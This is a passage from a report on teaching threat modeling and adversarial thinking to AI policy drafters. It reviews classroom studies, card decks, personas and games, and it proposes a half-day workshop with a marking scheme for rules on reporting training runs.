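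In *Adversarial Thinking*, Katz describes a longer version that he taught to 21 students in a network security course at Georgia Southern University in spring 2019. It took five class sessions, a total of six and a quarter hours. The students did the same exercise at the beginning and the end.

In the exercise, a company keeps customer data on an old mainframe that it can't secure. The data builds up from Monday to Friday, and the company clears it out at the weekend. An employee may copy the data and sell it. The student has 100 hours a week to audit the five daily logs, and each hour on a day's log adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a theft that day.

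Friday's data are worth five times as much as Monday's, so an inexperienced defender may want to guard Friday. The module's authors had already asked 33 computer science undergraduates to play the thief, and none of them chose Friday. Wednesday attracted 46% of them, Tuesday 36% and Thursday 18%. The score for a defender is the sum, over the five days, of

a × [10d − v(1 − d)]

where a is the share of thieves who chose that day, d is the chance of catching them and v is the value of the day's data, from 1 on Monday to 5 on Friday. A catch earns ten points, and a theft that succeeds costs the value of the data. Katz's materials then convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. The table applies the formula to three simple plans.

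| Plan | Total | On the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 hours on Friday | −2.82 | 0 |
| 20 hours on each day | −0.26 | 43 |
| All 100 hours on Wednesday | 3.16 | 100 |

Of the 19 students whose scores Katz compared, 16 improved, and the average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0012). But Katz doesn't describe a comparison group that took the test twice without the lessons. Some students may have improved because they had already thought about the problem once, or because the module included another exercise in dividing up scarce resources.

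The exercise is useful for anyone interested in policy because students have limited hours to allocate. A student who divides them evenly among the days scores only 43, so a high score depends on choosing between threats as well as thinking of them.

The exercise has a weakness, which is that the thieves never respond to the defence. Their choices were fixed in advance, so the plan that earns a perfect score leaves four days of the week unguarded. A real insider who learned of that plan would steal on one of those days. The exercise therefore measures how well a student predicts an opponent's first move when the opponent can't see the defence. But governments publish their rules, so a smuggler or a developer can read them before choosing how to get round them.

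### Analysing systems that students couldn't build

Young and Krishnamurthi come closest to studying people without engineering training, though their students were still not a close match. They taught an accelerated introductory computing course in autumn 2020 at Brown University, a highly selective American university. The class shrank from 122 students to 114 over the term. About two-thirds were in their first year, and most had little or no security training. But only about a tenth had never studied computing, and everyone had completed a month of beginners' programming to get in.

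Seven of the programming assignments came with an article or video and a question about it, which students answered in no more than three paragraphs. The researchers analysed 20 to 25 answers to each question. They recorded whether each answer considered people (their goals, their experience of the system, or concrete ways to misuse it) and whether it speculated about how the software worked inside.

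| Question | Answers analysed | Considered people or misuse | Speculated about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick a plagiarism detector | 25 | 5 | 13 |
| When does pooling opinions give bad results? | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| How do four websites handle unusual names? | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| Find similar YouTube searches with different results | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| How does a system impose its designer's assumptions? | 20 | 15 | 7 |
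| How could someone abuse the class discussion forum? | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Which human qualities do user profiles mishandle? | 20 | 15 | 3 |

Across the seven questions, 114 of the 163 answers (70%) dealt with people or misuse, and 37 (23%) dealt with how the software works. Young and Krishnamurthi had expected computing students to give more technical answers and were rather pleased that they didn't. Guesses based on little knowledge could have led the students to wrong conclusions, including a false sense of safety.

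The forum question is the closest to threat modeling. The forum's software marked teaching staff with a yellow star beside their names. One student noticed that anybody could add a star emoji to their surname and most readers would take them for staff. Another student, without knowing how to build a forum, found an honest-actor assumption about staff. The forum's safeguards seemed to assume that only students would abuse it, although staff could too.

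Young and Krishnamurthi conclude that students can do meaningful adversarial thinking before they have the technical knowledge to build what they analyse. The answers support this but don't show how good the thinking was. Nobody checked how many of the proposed abuses would work, or asked security professionals the same questions. The researchers also tried to count answers about misuse separately from answers that showed sympathy for users, but couldn't do it consistently. An answer about the frustrations of left-handed phone users therefore counts the same as one about impersonating a teacher. Only the forum question, which asked directly for abuses, gives much idea of how many students thought about an adversary.

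The study didn't test teaching either. The students had one class discussion of the early readings and about 50 words of written feedback per assignment, and the researchers did not follow individuals through the term. The results do offer some evidence that the ability isn't rare. The sample included work by 105 different students, nearly the whole class, and most of it showed at least some of what the researchers were looking for. If only a few gifted students could imagine how a system might go wrong, the counts in the table should be much lower.

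Young and Krishnamurthi thought the answers dwelt too much on social media and echo chambers. They list several subjects that hardly ever came up, including effects on children and questions of law. A policy writer would presumably do better on the law, but the pattern is a useful warning that people notice the misuses already in the news.

### What a ten-minute prompt changed

The students mostly did only what the questions asked for. On the fifth question, which was about examining a popular system, they could have opened an account under an invented identity and tried the system out. The question didn't call for an experiment, and none of the 20 sampled answers described one that earned credit.

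A controlled study at the University of Washington measured how much the wording of a question affects the threat models students write. Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Inclusive Security Intervention to Center Marginalized & Vulnerable Populations*, studied 117 undergraduates in a computer security course and repeated the study the next term with 108 others. Most were in their third or fourth year. Each student wrote a short threat model for an augmented-reality headset, covering what needs protection, who might attack it and how, and then did the exercise a second time.

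Between the two attempts, some students read that people often give different answers the second time. The others read that designers tend to picture a default user, with examples such as crash-test dummies built like adult men. The researchers asked this second group to think about people engineers might normally overlook. They counted how many students in each group then mentioned at least one marginalised or vulnerable group, or a threat particular to one.

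| | First study | Repeat study |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned such a group before any prompt | 14.5% | 7.4% |
| Afterwards, with the neutral text | 15.6% (10 of 64) | 2.2% (1 of 45) |
| Afterwards, with the text on overlooked people | 50.9% (27 of 53) | 36.5% (23 of 63) |

This is the best-designed experiment among these studies. It had a comparison group, the teaching assistants didn't know what the researchers expected, and the result held up with a different instructor. However, the researchers assigned whole lab sections to one text or the other, and each course had only four sections. A single talkative section could have influenced the result, although this is unlikely to have happened in both terms.

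The prompt sometimes changed whom students imagined as the attacker, as well as the victim. In one student's first answer, attackers stole personal data from "the user". In the second, the student considered disabled people who depend on the headset in everyday life and added people committing hate crimes to the list of attackers.

That student wasn't typical, though. The prompt was very good at bringing overlooked users to mind, but most of the increase came from mentions of children and of people with disabilities or other stigmatised identities. In the first study, the share of prompted students who mentioned children or others unable to consent rose from 2% to 34%. The prompt had little effect on mentions of targets of harassment and abuse, the category closest to adversarial thinking because these people most plainly face a human opponent. The share of students who mentioned them rose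 from 6% to 9% in the first study and from 2% to 3% in the repeat study.

Even the success was modest. Sim and colleagues measured the effect immediately and don't know how long it lasts. They counted mentions of those groups without judging whether the students understood their needs. In the repeat study, more than half of the prompted students mentioned no such group, minutes after reading a written request to do so.

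A similar prompt could have policy writers name a company that would profit from breaking the rule they are drafting. Nobody has tested it. It might work better than the Washington prompt because writers would have to name the adversary explicitly, or they might give a stereotyped adversary in every draft.

### Checklists and the spaces between parts

Software engineers often find threats with a checklist called STRIDE. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying what one did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The engineer draws a diagram of the system and checks each part for the six threats.

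Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, suspected that analyzing a system one part at a time makes students miss threats that arise between the parts. The British bank's cash cards had that kind of weakness, because nothing tied the PIN to the account. In autumn 2023, the instructor of a software engineering course at Purdue University added a lecture on systems thinking, which means studying how a system's parts affect one another and how the system looks from different points of view.

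The researchers randomly chose five team projects from that term and five from each of two earlier terms. They scored all 15 with two new rubrics, on a scale from 0 (no response) to 3 (advanced work).

| Average score out of 3 | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023, with the new lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE: describing the system | 2.85 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| STRIDE: analysing threats | 2.49 | 2.40 | 2.74 |
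| Systems thinking, overall | 1.65 | 1.45 | 2.55 |
| Of which: relationships between parts | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Of which: different perspectives | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

The gain in systems thinking is large, but the lecture may not have caused it. Students that term also received software that suggests threats automatically, and their assignment explicitly asked whether any risk came from several components interacting. The earlier assignment didn't include that question, so earlier teams had less reason to write about interactions. The course also permitted AI chatbots, which were far better and more widely used in late 2023 than in 2021. With only five projects per term, one unusually good team could also raise the average substantially.

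The row on perspectives matters most for adversarial thinking because it includes looking at the system as an outside attacker or a corrupt insider would. The taught teams scored exactly the same on that row as the 2021 teams. The improvement was greatest in relationships between parts, the subject of the new question.

The two projects that Joshi and colleagues compare in detail show that a team can do well on a checklist and still describe threats vaguely. Both teams did well on STRIDE, but when asked to describe the untrusted party at each boundary in its system, one wrote only "Outsider threat" and "Insider threat." The other named seven boundaries and explained what could cross each one. A bill that refers to "malicious actors" is vague in the same way as the first team's answer, and a drafter could tick every box on a form without fixing it.

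The choice of method also affects what people find. In *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), Forrest Shull and Nancy Mead of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared STRIDE with two alternatives. Teams that drew ideas from a deck of prompt cards covered almost every type of threat but also reported many threats that weren't real. Teams that invented particular attackers raised fewer false alarms and agreed with one another more, but they found only some of the types. A drafter who must defend each threat to a minister may prefer the shorter list, and an engineer checking for missed threats may want the longer one.

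### Professionals, months later

The studies of students followed them only until the end of the class or term. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues followed working adults for longer in *The Battle for New York* (2018). They taught a structured method of threat modeling, adapted from military planning, to 25 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were using it regularly in their work without reminders. After 120 days, defences the participants designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with weaknesses in three public servers.

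This is the only one of these studies in which the threat models led to changes in a real organisation, and the only one to check whether people kept up the habit. However, it had no untrained group for comparison, and the city might have blocked some of the 541 attempts without the training. The participants also defended computers for a living, and already had the technical knowledge, a daily use for the method and the authority to get their ideas carried out. A policy writer who works on one bill a year has less chance to practise, and might wait two years to learn whether a clause worked.

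In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers and colleagues (2023) took up Schneider's question by interviewing 21 cybersecurity professionals who already had the skill. They identified three habits: watching for things that look wrong, investigating them, and evaluating whether a flaw matters in its wider context. The habits develop in different ways, which suggests that one course is unlikely to teach them all. The interviews can't show whether other people could have learned the skill, because they didn't include anyone who had tried and failed.

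The habit of evaluating flaws gets the least attention in the studies of students. Young and Krishnamurthi gave credit for any concrete misuse, however unlikely. Sim and colleagues counted groups, and the Purdue rubric mostly rewarded detail, though its top marks for some threats required students to rank them. None of these studies recorded whether students had become more likely to propose absurd threats, which is the main risk of giving amateurs a little training. Only the mainframe exercise penalized students for worrying about the wrong thing.

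### From a list of threats to a better rule

Psychologists call applying something learned in one setting to another transfer, and it is known to be hard to achieve. In the Brown course, only 6 of the 163 answers referred to material from an earlier assignment, even though the assignments were weeks apart and dealt with related problems. More students may have used earlier material without saying so, because they had been told to be brief. But the settings are much less alike for a policy writer, who has to apply a lesson about a mainframe or a headset to a clause about training runs.

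A policy writer also has a different job from the students, because she has to write rules that can be enforced. Suppose a course teaches her to ask how a developer might avoid a compute threshold, and she realises that it could divide a training run among several cloud providers. She adds a sentence: "Developers must not divide a training run in order to avoid this duty." She would get full credit on any of the students' tests, because she has named an adversary, a method and a motive. But the rule is barely stronger than before, because no single provider could notice the offence. To fix that, the providers would have to share their reporting, so she would have to find out what that would cost them and whether the legislature would agree.

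She needed to think of the attack, and the studies give some reason to believe she could learn to do that. The remaining steps depend on legal drafting, technical advice and bargaining, which none of the studies examined. A trained writer might well list more threats without writing better rules.

A randomized trial could test whether adversarial thinking can be taught. Researchers would randomly assign policy writers to a course in threat modeling or an equally long course on something else, such as how chips work. Three months later, everyone would revise the same unfamiliar draft rule. Engineers who didn't know who had taken which course would try to find a cheap way around each version. If 30% of the comparison group's rules held up and the threat-modeling course raised that to 50%, researchers would need about 90 writers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.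 For a rise from 30% to 70%, they would need a little over 20 in each group to have the same chance. Recruiting for the larger trial would be difficult, but several think tanks could run the smaller one together.

Departments can try something quick before the result is in. Giving 200 drafters a ten-minute prompt like the one in Washington would take about 33 hours of working time, while putting them through Katz's module would take 1,250. If the prompt's effect wears off, that also matters less, because a department can print the prompt at the top of the drafting template, where writers will see it each time they start a new rule.

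## Exercises and courses for policy writers

Teachers already run threat-modeling lessons for public officials, journalists and students on non-technical cybersecurity degrees. A department that drafts AI rules could borrow much of the material, although it wasn't designed for people who write AI policy.

### Courses for people who aren't engineers

David Eaves teaches threat modeling to public-policy students in a 75-minute class, which he developed at the Harvard Kennedy School and now gives at University College London. *How David Eaves teaches Unit 6 (part 2)*, from Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age, gives the timings so that other lecturers can copy the class. Before class, students read a deck of prompt cards about attackers and an article on how someone might attack a city's computer systems.

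After a 10-minute introduction, Eaves spends 15 minutes on a scam email from his spam folder. The sender knew his name and one of his old passwords, claimed to have watched him visit embarrassing websites, and demanded $3,000. Eaves asks the class which capabilities the sender has and which he only pretends to have. Policy writers can use the same question when a company says it will move abroad if a bill passes.

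Students spend the next 40 minutes on the cards. They imagine they run a large American city and have 15 minutes to work in groups, ranking attackers' motives and methods by how likely each is to matter to the city government. Eaves has found that the exercise works better with a named city. He often chooses Atlanta because students can compare their rankings with a serious cyberattack that happened there. In the last ten minutes, the class discusses whom an attack would affect, which threats to deal with first, and how extra security can make a service harder to use.

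The groups rank motives and methods but not resources, so they don't have to consider what an attack would require. They also don't redesign anything after finding a threat. A class for policy writers would need to add both steps. The course notes also suggest having a security expert comment on the students' work.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's lesson for student journalists takes 40 to 45 minutes and has no prerequisites. After the bicycle example, each student chooses a piece of information to keep private and writes a threat model for it on a handout from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The teacher warns students beforehand that they will have to share their answers, which should discourage them from choosing a real secret. The teacher then asks for a show of hands from students who feel more confident about their security habits, then from those who feel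 more conflicted, and asks some students to explain why.

The journalists have an advantage over policy writers because they are protecting something of their own. They know what it is worth and how much inconvenience they will accept to protect it. A policy writer has to make those judgements for other people.

The US National Security Agency runs a programme that recognises colleges for teaching cybersecurity. NCAE-C's *Cyber Defense (CAE-CD) Knowledge Units (KUs)* (2024) requires undergraduate courses to cover three foundational and five core subjects, and colleges can choose a technical or a non-technical core. The non-technical core includes cyber threats, a subject whose first learning outcome requires students to compare attackers' "resources, capabilities/techniques, motivations and aversion to risk". These are close to the rows of the threat model for the bicycle thief, with aversion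 to risk in place of tolerance of being caught.

Katz notes that his game-theory module helps a college meet this requirement. The requirement is loose because NCAE-C sets no number of hours and doesn't require colleges to test every outcome, so one graduate may have spent a week comparing attackers while another heard a single lecture. "Non-technical" is also relative, since the cyber threat topics include hardware attacks and several kinds of software flaw.

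### Cards, personas and a test to cheat on

Prompt cards help people think beyond the threats already in the news. Eaves uses *The Security Cards* (2013), by Denning, Friedman and Kohno. The deck has 42 cards in four suits, which cover harm to people and the adversary's motives, resources and methods. The expertise card, from the suit *Adversary's Resources*, is about the skills the adversary has or can call on. Its examples include a novice at breaking into networks, an expert lock-picker and a proficient con artist.

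In the University of Washington's lesson plan (2013) for the deck, groups of three or four students spend seven to ten minutes sorting each suit by its relevance to a particular system. They then defend their order to the class. There is no right order, partly because "relevant" could mean that an attack is realistic, likely to succeed, or very harmful. Policy drafters should know which of these they mean when they call a threat "serious".

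Resource cards such as Impunity, Inside Knowledge, and Power and Influence suit companies and states well. The University of Washington offers templates for new cards, so a department could add "Owns the data centre" or "Can obey the text and defeat the purpose". Cards work best early, because they tend to produce implausible threats that someone has to remove later.

A persona is an invented attacker with a name, a job and habits. Using one helps a group keep the adversary's abilities fixed. If the group discusses only "a terrorist", people can give him new abilities, such as access to a government laboratory, whenever a defence seems to be working.

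Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft and wrote a textbook on it, reprints a set of attacker personas in *Attacker Lists* (2014). Microsoft staff built them from FBI data on cyberattacks, sorting attackers by four motives (curiosity, fame, personal gain and national interest) and four levels of skill. One persona, JoLynn Dobney, is a factory computer technician who repeatedly attacks her local library's website to contest a 25-cent late fine. A defender who thought only about attackers seeking money would overlook her.

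Shostack warns that many projects have failed because good attacker models are hard to make. He cites the software designer Alan Cooper, who developed personas and insists that they be based on intensive research. Some of that research already exists for chip smuggling. Indictments describe the brokers' routes, order sizes and false paperwork, so a drafter can build a persona from them.

Shostack also suggests treating the expert witness as an attacker. If prosecutors use a chip's failure to report its location as evidence of smuggling, the defence can hire an expert to testify about how often honest owners' chips fail to report.

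Cheating on a test lets students see a rule as an evader does. In *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, Conti and Caroland describe an exam they gave in a government course on cyber warfare. They told 20 students, on short notice, to write out the first 100 digits of pi from memory, and then told them to cheat, alone or together. Any student caught cheating would fail, and the most creative cheat would win a prize.

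The instructors caught nobody cheating. The winning student made a false textbook cover with the digits in matching type and stuck it on lightly with hair spray. Another student noticed that the instructors never handed out exam paper, so he wrote his answers in advance and turned them in. A third memorised ten digits and made up the other 90, betting correctly that the instructors wouldn't check them all. A developer could similarly make up parts of a long compliance report if officials only read the summary.

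Conti and Caroland admit they didn't try very hard to catch anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how difficult the cheating was. They believe students remember such exercises for a long time but give no evidence. They made clear that the permission to cheat covered only this test. They considered setting an impossible exam without telling students to cheat, but rejected the idea because it would put students in an unfair ethical position.

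For policy writers, the teacher could hand out an invented developer's records and a one-page reporting form. The prize would go to whoever best hid a large training run without writing anything false. Because they couldn't lie, participants would have to look for gaps in the form.

### Two games

Game theory trains people to work out an opponent's best choice before making their own. Katz's module introduces it with a battle from the Second World War. General Kenney's aircraft can search for a Japanese convoy north or south of an island, and the convoy can take either route. A table in the module shows how many days of bombing would follow from each pair of choices.

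| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 days | 2 days |
| Kenney searches south | 1 day | 3 days |

The convoy's commander does at least as well by sailing north as by sailing south, wherever Kenney searches. Kenney should therefore expect the convoy in the north and search there, even though that gives him two days of bombing instead of the three he would like. If he searched the south in the hope of three days, he would make the same mistake as a regulator that inspects for the violation it would most like to catch instead of the one a company would choose.

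In the second game, everyone picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, even if everyone picks 100, so picking a higher number than that makes no sense. If everyone realises this, nobody should go above 45, which is about two-thirds of 67, and perfectly logical players would continue down to 1. Real people usually stop after a step or two, so a player who picks 1 will probably lose. Players learn to estimate how far ahead their opponents actually think. Policy writers need different defences against a broker who has only read the export rule than against a firm whose lawyers have studied the inspectors' habits.

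In Katz's survey of his students, 75% agreed that the battle had helped them understand the basics of game theory, while only 56% agreed that the guessing game had helped them understand how many steps ahead people reason. A short course should probably start with the battle.

### Shostack's objection

Shostack has long argued that telling people to "think like an attacker" is bad advice. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on his blog Shostack + Friends, he compares it to telling them to think like a professional chef. Most people don't know how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour, and they know just as little about how an attacker works. The advice doesn't tell them what to do and may make them feel stupid. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), he recalls that a Microsoft developer told him this in 2006.

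*Modeling Attackers and Their Motives* (2014) warns that defenders who concentrate on one attacker can misjudge that attacker's next move and overlook other attackers. Shostack points out that the CIA, with thousands of analysts, didn't predict the collapse of the Soviet Union. A software company is unlikely to do better at predicting what a foreign hacking unit will do.

John Kelsey, a former security consultant, commented on the 2008 blog post that designers look for reasons an attack is impossible. The advice makes them look for reasons it might work. He often found serious flaws by asking a designer "why can't I do X?" two or three times. The designer usually had all the necessary information but had never used it to look for an attack. Policy drafters are in a similar position, because they know their own rule better than anyone.

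Another reader of the 2014 post, Dan Pastor, objected that motives determine which assets people attack and how. Engineers also disagree about this. A Google handbook teaches them to consider attackers' motives, profiles and methods, although it says that predicting security disasters is mostly guesswork even for experts.

Shostack instead starts with something people already understand, the thing they are making. Shostack (2024) proposes four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* and says they work for anything from crossing a busy street to planning a major life change. The table applies them to a duty to report large training runs.

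| Shostack's question | What a drafter might answer |
|---|---|
| What are we working on? | A form on which developers report any training run above a threshold |
| What can go wrong? | A developer splits a run among cloud providers, or honestly forgets to count fine-tuning |
| What are we going to do about it? | Collect cloud companies' records of large jobs, define what counts, and accept that we will miss some developers with their own data centres |
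| Did we do a good job? | Ask an engineer to find a cheap way round the form, and compare reports with cloud records after a year |

Shostack asks what people are "working on" because those parts are still easy to change, whereas asking what they are "building" could lead them to reopen every earlier decision. A drafter would therefore start with the clause on her desk rather than the whole statute. He left the word "fix" out of the third question because the team may decide to accept a problem. The last question can include asking people whether they would do the exercise again and recommend it to colleagues.

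Shostack later regretted, in *Who Are "We"?*, having implied that his techniques are universal. Microsoft's engineers could read a product's source code or talk to the people who made it, but outsiders usually can't. His example is a smart lock in the home of a woman with an abusive partner. The partner may know her password or demand control of the lock, and the lock may notify him if she resets it. Engineers' checklists don't help her because they assume the administrator is trustworthy.

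Shostack suggests that outsiders ask what the makers have delivered, how it will hurt the people affected, whether those people can protect themselves, and whether they should use it at all. He has not yet tested them on users. These questions would suit an official who has to decide whether to rely on a chipmaker's location software without seeing the code.

### What wargames add

A professor at a military academy told Shostack that adversarial thinking was central to the academy's teaching. This prompted him to read Martin van Creveld's *Wargames* and write *Adversarial Thinking and Wargames*. In a wargame, each player has limited forces and has to anticipate an opponent who is planning too. Players can practise strategy this way, though the game leaves out the fatigue, bad food and danger of a real war.

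Shostack sees three differences between military academies and commercial cybersecurity. Cadets choose a career in conflict and the academy selects among them, so they aren't typical students. They also spend several years learning to see the world in terms of fights. And they are preparing to command forces that can defeat an enemy, while a company's security team exists to help the company serve its customers.

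The differences in students and time apply to policy writers as well, so nobody should expect an afternoon's game to do what an academy does in years. The difference in situation matters less, because a government can act against its adversaries by fining a company, seizing a shipment or cutting off a buyer's supply. A game in which one side writes a rule, the other evades it and the first responds therefore resembles a regulator's work more closely than a software company's. Unlike Katz's mainframe exercise, it also lets the adversary react.

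### When to start with the adversary

Policy writers create the rule but are often outsiders to the technology it depends on. This suggests starting with the adversary when modeling threats to the rule, and with the system when modeling threats to any device inside it.

An official who went through a diagram of the chip location check part by part might notice that someone could copy the key. She would probably miss that a Chinese developer could rent chips remotely, because every part of the system would still work as intended. She is much more likely to find that evasion by asking what the developer wants, which is computing power and not the chips themselves.

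Starting with the adversary works best when the rule would cost a few identifiable parties a lot of money. Shostack's chef objection is weaker in this case because a drafter can learn far more about the incentives of large AI developers than an engineer can learn about those of an anonymous hacker. These developers publish policies, lobby legislators and hire former officials, and the drafter can also call a lawyer who advises them.

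The objection still fully applies to foreign intelligence agencies, whose plans she can't know. For them, she should use a capability tier from RAND's scale instead of guessing at their intentions. Starting with the system is also better for finding honest mistakes, such as a form that counts the same computation twice, and for rules that affect thousands of different users.

### A proposed half-day session

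The following proposed session combines these methods. Nobody has tested it as a course. It is for about 12 people, who each bring a one-page draft of a rule that somebody would benefit from evading. At least one participant should have worked for a regulated company, and a security engineer should join from the break onwards.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | The facilitator explains the exercise and asks everyone to keep the evasions confidential |
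| 15–35 | Participants try to hide a training run on a reporting form without lying |
| 35–55 | Each person marks what the draft protects and what it takes on trust |
| 55–95 | Each person names three adversaries and fills in their capability, budget and motive |
| 95–110 | Break |
| 110–155 | Pairs swap drafts and look for the cheapest evasion |
| 155–175 | Partners explain the evasions, and the engineer checks the costs |
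| 175–210 | Each person rewrites one paragraph |
| 210–235 | Another pair marks the work |
| 235–240 | Participants say whether they would do this again and recommend it |

Naming three adversaries should stop participants from fixing on the first one they think of. One should be a party that the rule binds, and another someone with inside access. The facilitator can prepare participants with an example from Mead's (2017) Carnegie Mellon University course, *Advanced Threat Modeling*. She asks students to name possible attackers of an electronic voting machine. Her list includes voters, election officials, the manufacturer's maintenance staff and the makers of the machine's components. Participants who thought only of foreign hackers will see that they had trusted the other people on the list without noticing.

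Participants then sort the motive and resource cards for each adversary and write down a figure for its budget. If they have no source for the figure, they write "guess" beside it so that the engineer knows what to check.

Before looking for ways to evade the draft, each partner explains to the author what it seems to require. This step borrows from *Experimental Approaches* (Shostack, 2014), which describes bringing two teams together to discuss a design. An attacker may find a gap where the teams disagree about how the design works. Similarly, if an author and a colleague read the same clause differently, a company's lawyers can choose whichever reading is cheaper for the company.

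For the rewriting, participants can use a formula from Mead's course: "Secure against attacker A with resources R with probability P under conditions C". Few drafters will be able to supply the probability, so they can instead name who will estimate it and when.

The marking scheme gives 20 marks. Its example draft reads, "Every developer must hire a qualified auditor each year to confirm that it has reported all serious safety incidents." All the figures are invented. The rows for capability, budget and motive show only the first adversary, but participants fill them in for all three.

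| Item | Marks | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 3 | "Hackers, rogue states and bad actors" | A developer about to raise money; an auditor who wants next year's contract; a manager whose bonus depends on a year without incidents |
| Capability | 3 | "Sophisticated" | Decides which test logs to keep and which the auditor sees |
| Budget | 3 | "Well-resourced" | Up to $4 million (guess), the cost of a three-month delay to a $200 million investment at 8% a year |
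| Motive | 3 | "To avoid regulation" | A reported incident would cause that delay |
| Cheapest evasion | 4 | "Lies to the auditor" | Deletes test logs after a week, at almost no cost; the draft doesn't forbid it, and the auditor has nothing to find |
| Rewritten paragraph | 4 | See below | See below |

The first four items carry one mark per adversary. Authors get no marks for an adversary if they can't explain its motive, which discourages them from adding a foreign intelligence service to every list. Participants earn the evasion marks by finding ways around their partner's draft. A workable method, its cost and an estimate of the chance of detection earn one mark each, and participants get one more if the engineer can't think of a cheaper method.

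A weak rewrite might be:

> Every developer must hire a highly qualified and fully independent auditor each year to confirm that it has reported all serious safety incidents. Developers must not attempt to evade this duty.

A strong one might be:

> Every developer must copy the log of each safety test to an outside archive as the test runs. Each year, an auditor chosen by the regulator will search the archive for unreported incidents and compare it with the developer's computing bills to find missing tests. We expect this to stop developers from discarding evidence after a bad result. It will not catch tests on machines that have no outside bill, or a developer that stops testing. We estimate the archive and audit will cost a large developer $300,000 a year.

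The paragraph earns one mark each for making evasion harder, riskier or less valuable, giving someone the means to notice it, stating what the rule won't catch, and stating the burden on honest parties. The weak rewrite scores zero because the developer can still delete its logs and the auditor still can't tell.

The strong rewrite scores four. Developers can no longer wait for a bad result before deciding whether to keep the log. A developer that rents all its computing would have to buy separate machines for secret tests. If these cost $6 million, evasion costs more than the $4 million delay it would prevent. But a developer that already owns suitable machines could still evade the rule cheaply. The author admits this gap, so a minister can decide whether it is acceptable.

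The session would take 48 hours of participants' time and about two and a half hours of the engineer's. High marks on the day would show only that people can follow the instructions with a facilitator in the room, so a month later the organisers should ask each participant for the first rule they drafted after the session and mark it with the same scheme.
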